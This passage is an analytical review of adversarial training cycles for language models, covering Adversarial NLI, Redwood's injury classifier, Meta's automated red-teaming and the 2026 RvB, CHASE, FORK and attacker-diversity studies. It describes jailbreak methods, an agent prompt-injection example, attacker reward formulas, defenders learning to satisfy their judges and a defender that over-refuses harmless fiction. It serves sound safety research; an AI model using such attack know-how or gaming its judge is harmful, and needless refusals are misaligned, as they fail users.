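Later in 2019, *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to natural language inference, in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. A failure here is a wrong answer, not a harmful one, but the cycle has the same steps. Models were mastering new benchmarks soon after researchers published them, partly by exploiting accidental patterns in the data. Nie and colleagues hoped that a "never-ending" loop of attack and retraining would provide a test that models could not soon master.

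Workers received a passage and a target answer, and tried to write a statement that fitted the answer but that the model would misjudge. They saw the model's probabilities after each try. Two other people checked each apparent success, and a third broke ties. Pay rose as the rounds became harder, and workers earned a bonus for each confirmed success.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia passages only |
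|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed errors, as a share of statements written | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| Average tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Average seconds per confirmed error | 199 | 355 | 284 | 337 |

The big improvement came between the first two rounds, and retraining explains only part of it. The team also replaced its first model, BERT, with the stronger RoBERTa, which got 48% of the first-round test right before it had seen any of the workers' examples. Training on those examples and one other dataset raised this to 69%. The team also raised the limit on tries from five to ten, which by itself would push up the average.

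The third round added news, fiction and other kinds of text, so the fairest comparison with the second round uses only Wikipedia passages. On those, the rate of confirmed errors fell slightly, from 8.1% to 6.9%. In the figures from Nie and colleagues, the time per error rose once and then stopped rising, although they write that it goes up with later rounds.

BERT offers a cleaner test of whether the repairs generalised, because workers attacked it only in the first round. Trained on none of the workers' examples, it got 28.8% of the third-round test right. Training on the first two rounds raised this to 33.4%, about what guessing would achieve, and adding the third round's examples raised it to 46.1%. Two rounds of repair therefore gave little protection against the third round's attacks, although some of the difficulty came from the new kinds of text. The extra training changed RoBERTa's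 accuracy on two older benchmarks by no more than about 0.2 percentage points.

Nie and colleagues expected to collect a new round whenever the existing ones became too easy, but the three recorded rounds became a fixed benchmark of the kind they had wanted to replace. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, sorted the test examples by the type of reasoning they required, to show developers where a model was weak. In *Lost in Inference* (2024), even the largest models tested scored no more than 70%, though newer models have probably done better. *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (2026) still uses the second round to evaluate small models.

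The recorded attacks have been public since 2019 and are still used to test models. *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) concedes that some may be in those models' training data, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a model would resist a new round of attacks.

### Redwood's attempt at near-perfect reliability

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted methods for systems in which a single failure could be catastrophic. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used a harmless task to stand in for such systems. A language model added one sentence to short pieces of fan fiction, and a classifier had to block every sentence that introduced a physical injury.

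The classifier blocked any sentence to which it gave more than roughly a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. It therefore rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones, a false positive rate that few products could tolerate. These rejections did little harm here because the language model could generate another continuation, and human judges rated the filtered continuations about as highly as unfiltered ones.

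In the first round, contractors wrote attacks unaided. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased their successful attacks to produce more examples. Contractors were finding the classifier harder to beat, so the researchers built a rewriting tool for the third round. It highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested plausible replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the score. The contractor still had to make sure the story contained an injury.

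Without the tool, contractors took 20 minutes on average to beat the original classifier and 44 minutes to beat the final one. With the tool, they took 13 and 26 minutes. Training therefore roughly doubled the working time needed to beat the classifier. For the main comparison, the researchers assigned each contractor a random version of the classifier each day without revealing which, so the result does not depend on which contractors attacked which version. Attacks on the final version also worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that training introduced few new faults.

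The original and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injuries in a random sample of ordinary stories. With so few failures, the test could not have detected a modest improvement.

In September 2022, Ziegler, posting as dmz, wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the team had fallen well short of its aim and that the tone of Redwood's first public account of the project had been too positive. A colleague using the tool had needed about 40 minutes to write a passage that the final classifier let through even though it described a graphic and unmistakable injury.

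Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks. The team had told contractors to push the score as low as possible, so they wrote borderline cases, and many contractors repeated the same simple tactics. The team had updated the model only once while collecting attacks with the tool. In hindsight, Ziegler would have preferred many small batches with retraining after each, so that a tactic stopped working soon after someone discovered it. He did not think the project had shown that adversarial training fails, because a larger model and better choices might have changed the outcome.

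Given his explanation, the doubled time shows only that the same contractors, working in the same way, were slower against the final classifier. An attacker with different habits might not have been. Redwood's Nate Thomas later agreed that *Adversarial NLI* and Dynabench, Meta's platform for similar data collection, were the right comparison for the project. He added that the one Dynabench model he had tried seemed much less robust than Redwood's. This was an informal impression, but it suggests that the standard for robustness was low.

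### What carried over, and what it cost

All three cycles kept their attacks and trained each new version on the whole collection. Redwood also released its attack data, its classifiers and a public version of the rewriting tool.

The tool is the best evidence from these years for the flywheel claim. The team built it because the first attacks had made further ones harder to find, and it cut the time per successful attack by 35% against the original classifier and 41% against the final one. The tool recovered most of the speed that attackers had lost to training, but contractors using it still took 26 minutes to beat the final classifier, six minutes longer than contractors without it had taken to beat the original.

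The attackers' skill also mattered. Ziegler and colleagues report that members of the research team, using the same tool as the contractors, produced more blatant failures, partly because they searched differently. The classifier could not have learned about those failures from the contractors' attacks.

Successful attacks took longer to produce in later rounds. At the speeds Redwood measured with the tool, 5,000 successful attacks would take about 1,080 hours of work against the original classifier and 2,170 against the final one. The averages in *Adversarial NLI* imply that writers spent roughly 1,270 hours producing some 16,000 confirmed errors, not counting the time other people spent checking them.

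Checking became harder too, because subtle attacks are closer to the line between a failure and an acceptable answer. Checkers confirmed 62% of the apparent errors in the first round of *Adversarial NLI* and about half in the next two. Redwood's labellers disagreed on 0.4% of ordinary examples but 10% of attacks. Mistakes that checkers miss waste money and also train the next version on wrong labels.

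*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) examines what many years of such rounds would achieve. Running them in full would have taken too much time and money, so the researchers limited the task to a small number of passages. This let crowdworkers write examples over twenty rounds, some against a model that the researchers kept updating, some against a fixed model and some with no model to attack.

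Developers of commercial chatbots paid large numbers of people to attack their models. According to Ge and colleagues, Meta had more than 350 people attack Llama 2-Chat and gathered their prompts in 14 batches over several months. Anthropic collected 42,000 attack prompts from more than 100 crowdworkers for its first Claude model.

### A model takes over the writing

In 2023 it was unclear whether an automated attacker could keep finding failures in a model that changed after every round. Ge and colleagues, who worked mainly at Meta, tested this with two copies of the same language model, one as attacker and one as target. They started with about 2,400 prompts written by people, using 1,700 to train the attacker and the rest as a test set.

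In each round, the attacker wrote variations on the prompts that had worked in the previous round, and the target answered them. Two scoring models then rated every answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The attacker was trained on the prompts that drew unsafe answers, and the target was trained on its own answers that scored well on both measures. After the start, people did not need to write any attacks or example answers.

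The table shows the share of prompts that drew an unsafe answer, as judged by the safety scorer.

| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's human-written test set | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's human-written test set | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| New prompts from the attacker | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

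The target improved on both fixed test sets, but the gains slowed, and the last round added very little on Anthropic's prompts. The attacker did slightly better in round 2 than in round 1 even though the target had improved, as the flywheel claim predicts. By round 4, the attacker's success rate had fallen by two-thirds.

Training the attacker made a difference, since an attacker that was only given examples of successful prompts, with no change to its weights, did worst of the methods compared. A well-known automated method that adds optimised strings of text to a request did best in round 1, but became much less effective once the target had trained on such attacks.

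The main result was an 85% fall in unsafe answers on the team's test set. However, the safety scorer that measured the fall had also selected the training data, so the target may have learned to satisfy the scorer. When people judged the answers, the unsafe share fell from 17.2% to 8.0%, a fall of just over half. By the same human judgement, 4.2% of answers from Llama 2-Chat, which had hundreds of red-teamers, were unsafe.

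The target's helpfulness score on the team's own harmless prompts was 3–4% lower after round 4 than after round 1, and it barely changed on a public benchmark. The loss is small, but a helpfulness score measures overall answer quality and may not show an increase in refusals of harmless requests.

Ge and colleagues stopped after round 4 because the attacker no longer succeeded often enough to supply training data for another round. Cycles with human attackers had struggled because each successful attack was expensive, but this one produced too few successes almost regardless of spending. The team suggested adding other automated methods or human attackers to expose the target to attacks its usual opponent had not tried.

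They also left multi-turn attacks, which are spread over several turns of a conversation, for later work. *MTSA* (2025), which uses their method as a baseline, trains models against these attacks. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) automated multi-turn attacks in several languages and found up to 195% more safety failures in non-English conversations than with single English prompts.

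## Automated attackers and defenders over several rounds in RvB, CHASE and FORK

Ge and colleagues ended their automated cycle in 2023 because the attacker no longer succeeded often enough to supply training data. In 2026, three more teams published cycles in which models do both the attacking and the repairing. *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues) repaired program code and safety rules without retraining any model. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues) retrained both the attacker and the defender. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues) improved a guardrail, which is a model that approves or blocks each action an agent proposes. The guardrail was improved against an attacker that reads every message it sends.

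| | RvB, code | RvB, safety rules | CHASE | FORK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Gemini 3.0 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B | Hermes 4 (14B) | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| System under attack | Pharmacy software | Chatbot on Qwen2-7B | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Agent on Qwen3-Next-80B |
| What the attacker sees | The running program | The chatbot's answers | The request to rewrite, and a score during training | Actions, tool results and all guardrail messages |
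| Repair | Gemini 3.0 Flash edits the code | GPT-4o-mini adds rules | Training changes the defender's weights | Claude Sonnet 5 revises written guidance for Qwen3-32B |
| Rounds | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

### RvB: repairs without retraining

Both agents in RvB start every round with no memory of the previous one, so progress carries over only as patched code or extra rules in the system under attack. Repeated rounds can therefore harden that system, but they cannot make the attacker more skilled.

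The code task used ten vulnerabilities in a pharmacy management program. The attacking agent explored the program, tried to exploit it, and reported each successful exploit, along with the affected file and the cause. The repairing agent used the report to patch the fault and restarted the program. If the patch failed, it had up to three more tries. A defence counted as successful only if the attack failed and the program still worked.

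| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful defences | 60% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Distinct exploits found so far | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

With ten vulnerabilities, the gain from 60% to 90% is a difference of three. Huang and colleagues interpret the rise from five exploits to seven as a sign that the attacker became more capable. But the exploit count is a running total, so it cannot fall, and an unchanged attacker may also find something new when it gets another turn. If each exploit belongs to one vulnerability, the attacker never broke at least three of the ten. Those would count as successful defences whether or not anyone had repaired them.

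The comparison with a team of purely cooperative agents is more informative. Those agents, which looked for faults and repaired them without an attacker's reports, fixed 70% of the vulnerabilities at some point in their run, but at worst their patches broke the program in 60% of cases. RvB's patches never broke it, and its whole process used 18% less text, counting what the models read and wrote. Huang and colleagues found in the logs that precise attack reports kept the repairing agent from making indiscriminate changes. This is good evidence for repairing in response to real attacks, though a single round would provide that benefit.

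In the second task, the team defended a chatbot. They chose a model partly because its safety training was weak, so that any improvement would have to come from the guardrail. For each harmful goal, the attacker could try three strategies with up to ten attempts each. GPT-4o-mini then looked for patterns in the successful attacks and wrote new rules, which the team tested on harmless requests before the next round.

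The attacker reached every goal at first, but by the fourth and last round the guardrail protected 45% of them. For the goals the attacker did reach, the average number of attempts rose from 1.50 to 11.09. If it also used all 30 attempts on each goal it failed to reach, it needed about 36 attempts per success in the last round, about 24 times as many as at first.

The rounds also became more expensive, rising from $1.00 for the first to $4.31 for the fourth at the reference prices Huang and colleagues used. These sums are tiny, but a flywheel should make the same progress cheaper over time, and here each new set of successful attacks took more work.

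Huang and colleagues also replayed each round's successful attacks against the later guardrails. The newest guardrail did better than its predecessors even on the oldest attacks, so new repairs were not reopening old weaknesses. This is less surprising than it would be after retraining, because the blue team added new rules to the old ones and could keep every earlier repair in place. Adding rules usually makes a guardrail block more harmless requests, but Huang and colleagues report a false positive rate near zero in all rounds. However, they measured it on the harmless requests used to validate the rules. DeepSeek-V3 had written three of these for each harmful request, and real users' requests are probably more varied.

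The team also tested the first and last guardrails on public benchmarks. On JailbreakBench, the defence rate rose from 96% to 99%, although the first guardrail had stopped the adaptive attacker on none of its goals. A company that relied on the benchmark would have seen little room for improvement.

Huang and colleagues conclude that attack and defence approach a "practical equilibrium" at which further attacks are prohibitively expensive. They argue from information theory that each round gives the attacker evidence about the defence, so its uncertainty should never increase and its attacks should become more specific. Evidence about a fixed fact doesn't increase uncertainty on average, but the defence changes after every round. The argument also assumes that the attacker remembers what it learned. Huang and colleagues answer that the repaired system serves as the memory, since old attacks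 no longer work on it, but the attacker still doesn't learn from this which new ones will succeed. The defence rate was still rising when the experiment ended, and the cost of attacking was hardly prohibitive, since an attacker reached more than half of its goals for a few dollars.

The paper acknowledges that its method depends on the reasoning ability of the underlying models, that it tested only a small set of web vulnerabilities, and that real attackers and defenders do not take turns.

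### CHASE: both sides retrained

In CHASE, the attacker receives a harmful request and rewrites it once. It starts with no examples of known jailbreaks. Both models learn by reinforcement learning, which samples several outputs for the same input and shifts the model's weights toward those that score best. The attacker's score is

reward = bypass × intent, with bypass = (1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c*) / 2

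Here *r* is 1 if the defender refuses and 0 otherwise, and *s* and *c* rate how specific and how convincing its answer is, from 0 to 1. Intent, also from 0 to 1, rates how far the answer fulfils the original request. Multiplying bypass by intent prevents an attacker from scoring well by rewriting a dangerous question into an innocent one. Such a rewrite might score 0.9 for bypass and 0.1 for intent, which would average 0.5 but have a product of only 0.09.

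The defender trained on about 800 plain harmful requests and 800 successful rewrites. Reinforcement learning worked poorly because it needs both good and bad answers to the same request, but the original model refused nearly all the plain requests and answered nearly all the rewrites. After this stage, the defender refused 48% of the rewrites. Markasserithodi and colleagues then sampled many answers from the half-trained model, kept its best refusals and trained it to imitate them, along with ordinary helpful answers so that it would not learn to refuse everything.

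Each version was tested on five kinds of attack that were absent from the defender's training. The StrongREJECT measure gives zero for a refusal and higher scores for more specific and convincing answers, up to a maximum of one. The average score fell from 0.479 for the original model to 0.272, 0.162 and 0.115 over three iterations.

Each iteration therefore removed a smaller share of the remaining harm (43%, then 40%, then 29%). If the reductions keep shrinking by the same factor as between the second iteration and the third, the score will level off at about 0.08, but three iterations are too few to show that it will.

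The average hides large differences between attacks. The scores below are averages over two sets of 100 harmful requests.

| Attack method | Original | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (revises its wording after each reply) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| TAP (searches a tree of rewordings) | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| AutoDAN (evolves prompts by mutation) | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
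| PAP (uses persuasion) | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Translation into less common languages | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

PAIR, which adapts to refusals over several turns, remained the strongest attack. Even the third version refused fewer than half of its attempts. Translation attacks became slightly more harmful, perhaps because training in English had weakened refusals in other languages.

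The defender again looked stronger against recorded attacks than against live ones. When Markasserithodi and colleagues replayed PAIR attacks from a public collection, none succeeded against the first version of the defender. When they ran PAIR directly against that version, using requests from the same benchmark, the defender refused only 11% of them. The two tests used different judges, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

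An ablation tested whether the kind of attack used for training matters by training another defender in the same way, but on PAIR attacks. PAIR's scores fell by 87% and 72% on the two sets of requests, but the average over all five attack methods fell by only 29%, compared with 43% for the first CHASE defender. The first defender, trained on more varied attacks, was therefore less effective against PAIR but more effective overall. A repair can generalise beyond the attacks used for training, but testing only on those attacks would give a misleading picture of the protection it provides.

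#### How more attacks can succeed and do less harm

CHASE's own attacker got an answer instead of a refusal for 51% of requests in the first iteration, 62% in the second and 76% in the third, but its average harm score fell over the same period.

| CHASE attacker | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests answered | 51% | 62% | 76% |
| Average harm of an answer | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
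| Average harm over all requests | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The last row is the product of the first two, apart from rounding. In the first iteration, the defender answered about half the requests, and those answers scored near the top of the harm scale. By the third, it answered three-quarters, but most of these answers were vague or implausible. Markasserithodi and colleagues attribute this to the attacker, which could no longer get past the defender while preserving the original intent. The defender's training may also have contributed, because it rewarded refusals that steer the user toward safe information, and a judge might count some of those replies as unhelpful answers.

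A company that tracked only the raw success rate would conclude that the cycle was making its model less safe. If it tracked only the harm score, it might think the attacker had almost stopped improving, even though the attacker was getting more requests answered each round. The harm score is closer to what a company cares about, but a low average can still include a few dangerous answers, so the company should also report how many answers exceed a fixed level of harm.

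The defence also looks weaker when measured by the harm score of CHASE's own attacker. That score fell by only 9% between the second iteration and the third, and on JailbreakBench requests it barely changed, from 0.311 to 0.306. Each new attacker presumably faced the defender from the previous iteration, so these two attackers would have faced the defenders from the first and second iterations. Harm from the five outside methods fell by 40% between those two defenders. Unlike the outside methods, CHASE's attacker retrained between iterations, which apparently let it recover much of the harm score it would otherwise have lost.

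#### What the hardening cost

The first CHASE defender refused none of 100 harmless requests, but these came from the same collection as the harmless examples in its training. On XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, it refused 56% overall and 92% of those set in a game or a story. Its score on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation and reasoning marked out of ten, fell from 7.42 to 5.50.

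Markasserithodi and colleagues defend these refusals as interpretable, because jailbreaks often use fiction and role-play and the defender has learned to distrust both. That explains the mistakes, but a crime novelist would still find them unacceptable. They report these side effects only for the first iteration, so the reader cannot tell how the model's usefulness changed during the further fall from 0.272 to 0.115. An acceptance rule like the one in *Safin-1.5* would probably have rejected even the first version.

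They also caution that they used only one base model and one training configuration, and that models judged all the results. They had checked the model that judged intent against human ratings of 100 answers and found a correlation of 0.84. The three raters had co-written the paper, and two of the three pairs of raters agreed only moderately.

### FORK: every attacker against every guardrail

A guardrail that blocks an agent's action has to return some message to the agent. Man and colleagues, most of them at Amazon's AWS AI Labs, give the example of a user who asks an assistant to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The notice raises the rent, and an attacker has added a false account number to it. The assistant proposes paying the new rent to the false account, and the guardrail blocks the payment.

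If the guardrail returns only a refusal, the assistant gives up and the rent payment stays wrong. If it reveals the rule that a new recipient must appear in two records, the assistant looks for a second record and the attacker supplies one. A better message refers to the existing rent payment and the user's request to change only the amount. The assistant can then correct the payment without the attacker learning anything it can use.

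FORK aims to teach a guardrail both when to block and what to say. Each of its 65 training cases pairs a harmful goal with a harmless one in the same simulated world, so a guardrail that blocks everything fails on half of the goals. The attacker gets up to five attempts at each harmful goal and reads the record of its earlier ones. A program checks the state of the simulated world for the harm, so no model has to judge success. Claude Sonnet 5 then compares the successes and failures and revises the written guidance for either the attacker or the guardrail. It uses the complete record to revise the guardrail's guidance, but only what a real attacker could have observed to revise the attacker's.

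The team keeps every version, called a checkpoint, of both the attacker and the guardrail. It records the share of harmful goals that each attacker reaches against each guardrail in a grid *M*, with one row per attacker and one column per guardrail. It then solves

maximum over *x* of [ minimum over *y* of *x*ᵀ*My* ]

where *x* and *y* are mixes of attackers and guardrails. The solution shows which opponents each side should practise against. This is close to the double oracle method, with models searching for good replies in place of exact best ones. FORK also gives every old checkpoint a small chance of selection. In the end, however, the team deploys one fixed guardrail and not a mix.

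After training, Man and colleagues ran every attacker against every guardrail on the 65 cases. Each rate below is the share of harmful goals reached within five attempts.

| Guardrail | Average over all attackers | Latest attacker when the guardrail was made | Next attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0% | – | – |
| First revision | 36.5% | 35.9% | 37.5% |
| Second revision | 32.7% | 31.2% | 35.9% |
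| Third revision | 32.7–37.5% | 37.5% | 39.1% |
| Fourth revision | 32.7–37.5% | – | – |

#### Why a grid shows more than a curve

The usual way to chart a hardening cycle is to plot each new attacker's success against the guardrail it has just trained on. In FORK that gives 37.5%, 35.9% and 39.1%, the last column of the table. The curve is flat, which could mean that neither side improved, that both improved at the same pace, or that they cycled through the same attacks and defenses, as in the screening game when the blue team always answered the latest attack.

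Testing every attacker against every guardrail can separate these possibilities. Suppose the newest attacker scores 40% in each of three rounds. If the third attacker scores 80% against the first guardrail, and the first attacker only 10% against the third guardrail, both sides have become stronger. If all nine pairings give 40%, nothing has changed. If the first attacker does better than the third against the third guardrail, a repair may have reopened an old weakness.

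In FORK, guardrails tested against the same set of attackers made real progress at first, from 51.0% to 36.5% to 32.7%, and then stopped improving. The attacker was still improving when successive versions were tested against the same guardrail, though very slowly. One case is worth about 1.5 percentage points, so the three gains in the table amount to one, three and one additional cases, and some or all of them may be due to chance.

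The grid also shows that the newest attacker was not always the most dangerous. The third attacker was the strongest against the original guardrail and its first two revisions, the second against the third revision, and the fourth against the last. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* presents a method for continuously training a single model in both attack and defence, because attackers trained in alternation with defenders tend to specialise in obsolete exploits. The FORK results suggest keeping some of those exploits, since a later guardrail may be vulnerable to them again.

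A grid can compare only the checkpoints a team has made, and its worst case is limited to the strongest attacker in the collection. It also needs *n*² test runs for *n* versions of each side, so the number of runs grows quickly in a long cycle.

Man and colleagues deployed the second revision, which had the lowest average and the lowest worst-case rate, at 35.9%. They discarded the changes from the last two guardrail rounds. They note that these results come from the training cases, so they are useful for choosing a version but not for estimating success on new cases.

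#### What the rounds added

FORK's test on new cases drew on 677 published scenarios and used a different model as the attacker. In the 474 scenarios where the guardrail was given the user's real request, attacks reached 78.4% of harmful goals without a guardrail and 14.1% with FORK using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the guardrail model, averaged over three agents. The ablations, which used the weaker Qwen3-32B, measured how much of the improvement came from repeated rounds.

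| Guardrail | Harmful goals reached | User's tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% |
| No learned guidance, fixed message | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| No learned guidance, with explanations | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Guidance learned against an attacker that never improves | 35.8% | 64.2% |
| Guidance learned only against the latest opponent | 36.2% | 67.5% |
| Full FORK | 31.1% | 68.4% |

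Most of the security came from the initial instructions. A guardrail with no learned guidance and one fixed message allowed slightly fewer attacks than the full system. With Sonnet 4.5 as the guardrail and the same agent, the two were again nearly equal, at 22.8% and 22.1%. The large fall from 78.4% to 14.1% is therefore little evidence of the effect of repeated hardening. The rounds did make explanations safe enough to use, and the explanations let the agent finish more of its work. In the Sonnet version, the share of the user's tasks completed under attack rose from 64.0% to 86.1%. A company would value that gain, but it is a gain in usefulness rather than security.

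The two partial versions test the flywheel claim more directly. Guidance learned against an improving attacker let through 31.1% of harmful goals, compared with 35.8% when the attacker never changed. Practising against a mix of old and new opponents instead of only the latest one helped by a similar amount. These results support the idea that a stronger, more varied opponent produces a better defence, but Man and colleagues trained each version only once because of the cost, and differences this small could change with another run.

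They list further limits. An attacker with time to prepare against the finished guardrail might find other weaknesses. The main test assumes that the system receives the user's real request through a channel no attacker can alter. Messages may also remain exploitable in untested settings.

### What the three curves support

CHASE and FORK both made their largest gains at the start. The first iteration of CHASE accounts for 57% of its total reduction in harm, and the first revision of FORK's guardrail accounts for 79% of the improvement up to its best version. RvB's code defence made no progress between the first and second rounds, then improved in steps. Its safety rules gave no protection at first and were still improving in the fourth round.

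Only FORK clearly reached a plateau, where the attacker could still achieve about a third of the harmful goals. CHASE shows diminishing returns, but its score was still falling after the third iteration, and RvB stopped too early to show a plateau or diminishing returns. These scores aren't enough to conclude that CHASE is safer than FORK, because CHASE's main score comes from outside attack methods that never trained against the new defender, while FORK's average includes attackers built to target its defender.

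None of the three experiments shows later rounds becoming more productive. In RvB, each round of the safety task used more resources than the last. CHASE's attacker produced more successful rewrites each round, but they were less harmful and improved the defender less. FORK's attacker kept adding tactics and succeeded in one to three more cases per round. Automated attackers also often try less varied attacks as they train, which would make a plateau look safer than it is.

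Five rounds with ten vulnerabilities, or four with 65 cases, are too few to distinguish a permanent plateau from a slow decline. The CHASE scores fit a floor near 0.08, but they also roughly fit a decline in inverse proportion to the number of iterations, which would eventually approach zero. None of the three papers reports repeating its whole cycle several times with different random choices, which would show how much the curves vary.

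The use of small models also limits the conclusions. RvB's chatbot and CHASE's defender have seven and eight billion parameters, probably far fewer than leading commercial models. A larger defender may generalize better from the same attacks and refuse fewer harmless requests, and a larger attacker may keep finding new attacks for longer. So the size of the gains and the height of the plateau probably won't carry over to larger models. FORK offers some evidence on stronger models, since it used Claude Sonnet 5 to attack in training and tested its finished guidance on agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But it ran the rounds with only one agent model and one guardrail model.

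The judges matter most in RvB's safety task and in CHASE. In RvB, the same model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the attacks and decided whether they had worked. CHASE used the StrongREJECT scale both to reward the attacker and to measure the result, and used the scale's refusal check to select the defender's training answers. As in the work of Ge and colleagues, the models may have learned to satisfy the judge. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) argues that a fixed evaluator cannot provide reliable safety training over the long term, and trains the evaluator as a third model alongside the attacker and defender. This might let the judge keep up with unfamiliar attacks. It would also change the standard of measurement from round to round, so showing progress would require a second, unchanging judge, preferably human.

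FORK avoids most of this problem because a program can check whether money moved or a calendar entry appeared. This kind of check would also work for the e-mail assistant that forwards a tax document, but not for judging how dangerous a chatbot's answer is.

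## Loss of variety in trained attackers

An automated attacker can supply the blue team with successful attacks, but the number of successes doesn't show how many different faults they expose. An attacker that has found one working trick can use it a thousand times. Once the defender has trained on these attacks and learned to resist them, the attack success rate falls, although every other fault remains. Human attackers bring ideas from outside the cycle, but a trained attacker must keep producing new kinds of attack by itself.

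*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, reported that an attacker lost variety when it trained alongside a defender. In November 2026 Chris Tava published two papers on this loss, one measuring it and the other looking for its cause.

### Why a reward for success narrows an attacker

Tava's attacker learned by group-relative policy optimization, a common form of reinforcement learning. It writes 16 attacks for the same harmful request, and a judge gives each a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Training then weights each attack by its advantage:

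advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

If four of the 16 attacks succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the attacker more likely to write the successful attacks and less likely to write the failed ones. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group. The advantages are the same whether or not the four successes resemble one another.

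A difference in success rates can compound over repeated rounds. Suppose an attacker uses two kinds of attack equally often, and one succeeds 30% of the time and the other 20%. If each kind's share of the next round equals its share of the current successes, the better kind grows from 50% of attacks to 60% after one round, 69% after two and 98% after ten. By then the attacker has almost stopped using the other kind, even though it still succeeds 20% of the time.

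A defender that learns might interrupt this loss of variety. If repairs cut the success rate of the most-used kind of attack to 10%, the less-used kind becomes the better choice and its share grows again. But repairs might also block the alternatives, leaving the attacker with fewer attacks that work. Experiments are needed to find out which effect is stronger.

### How far variety fell

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker against Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. In each update, the attacker wrote 1,536 attacks, 16 for each of 96 harmful requests (which the paper calls "behaviours"). After every two attacker updates, the defender trained once on successful attacks and on harmless requests that it should still answer. Tava did three runs of 12 rounds each, so each run had 24 attacker updates and 12 defender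 updates.

To measure variety, he had each version of the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other requests. An embedding model turned every attack into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content lay close together. He averaged the distances between attacks on the same request and compared the total with that of the untrained attacker:

variety retained = sum of average distances now / sum of average distances before training

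A value of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as at the start. In the second run, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, which gives a value of 0.60. Tava chose 0.75, a loss of one quarter, as his threshold for a clear reduction.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety retained after round 4 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| After round 8 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| After round 12 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
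| Requests on which the first attack succeeded, untrained attacker | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, after round 12 | 85% | 58% | 77% |

The success figures are for attacks on the original defender, so they measure how much the attacker learned regardless of the repairs. In two runs, variety rose well above its starting level before it fell, so a short experiment could have found that training makes attacks more varied.

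Part of the measured fall in variety occurs because attacks grew longer in all three runs, and longer texts tend to lie closer together in the embedding. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the attackers had kept 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72 of their variety. This comparison is rough because Tava sorted pairs of attacks into three bands by length, and in the later part of two runs more than 90% of the pairs fell into the longest band, which has no upper limit.

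He also sorted successful attacks automatically into seven broad families. Requests framed as fiction or thought experiments made up 14% of successes in the first three updates and 63% in the last three. But the third run lost as much variety as the others, even though it ended with four families that each made up 17% to 32% of successes. An attacker can use several families and still write nearly the same attack each time within each one.

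These measures are limited because the three runs share the same 26 test requests, no person checked the labels, and Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results. Because he used only one design, he could not tell whether the changing defender had caused the loss of variety.

### Looking for the cause

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, added the missing comparisons. One attacker trained alongside a learning defender, as before. Another trained against a frozen defender, and a third trained against a learning defender but took training steps half as large.

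| | Learning defender | Frozen defender | Learning defender, half-size steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety retained after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Variety retained after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Attacks that succeeded after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Attacks that succeeded after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |
| Advantage of resembling an earlier winner, updates 2–12 | 13.3 points | 13.5 points | 13.8 points |
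| The same, updates 13–24 | 10.4 points | 11.0 points | 14.3 points |

An attacker facing a frozen defender lost variety sooner than one facing a defender that was still learning, though by the end the two were almost equally varied. This suggests that the defender's learning was not the main cause of the loss. Training the attacker with half-size steps preserved variety at first, largely because the attacker had learned so little. When 40% to 60% of its attacks succeeded, it was less varied than the attacker trained with full-size steps had been at the same success rate, though only a few checkpoints fall in that range.

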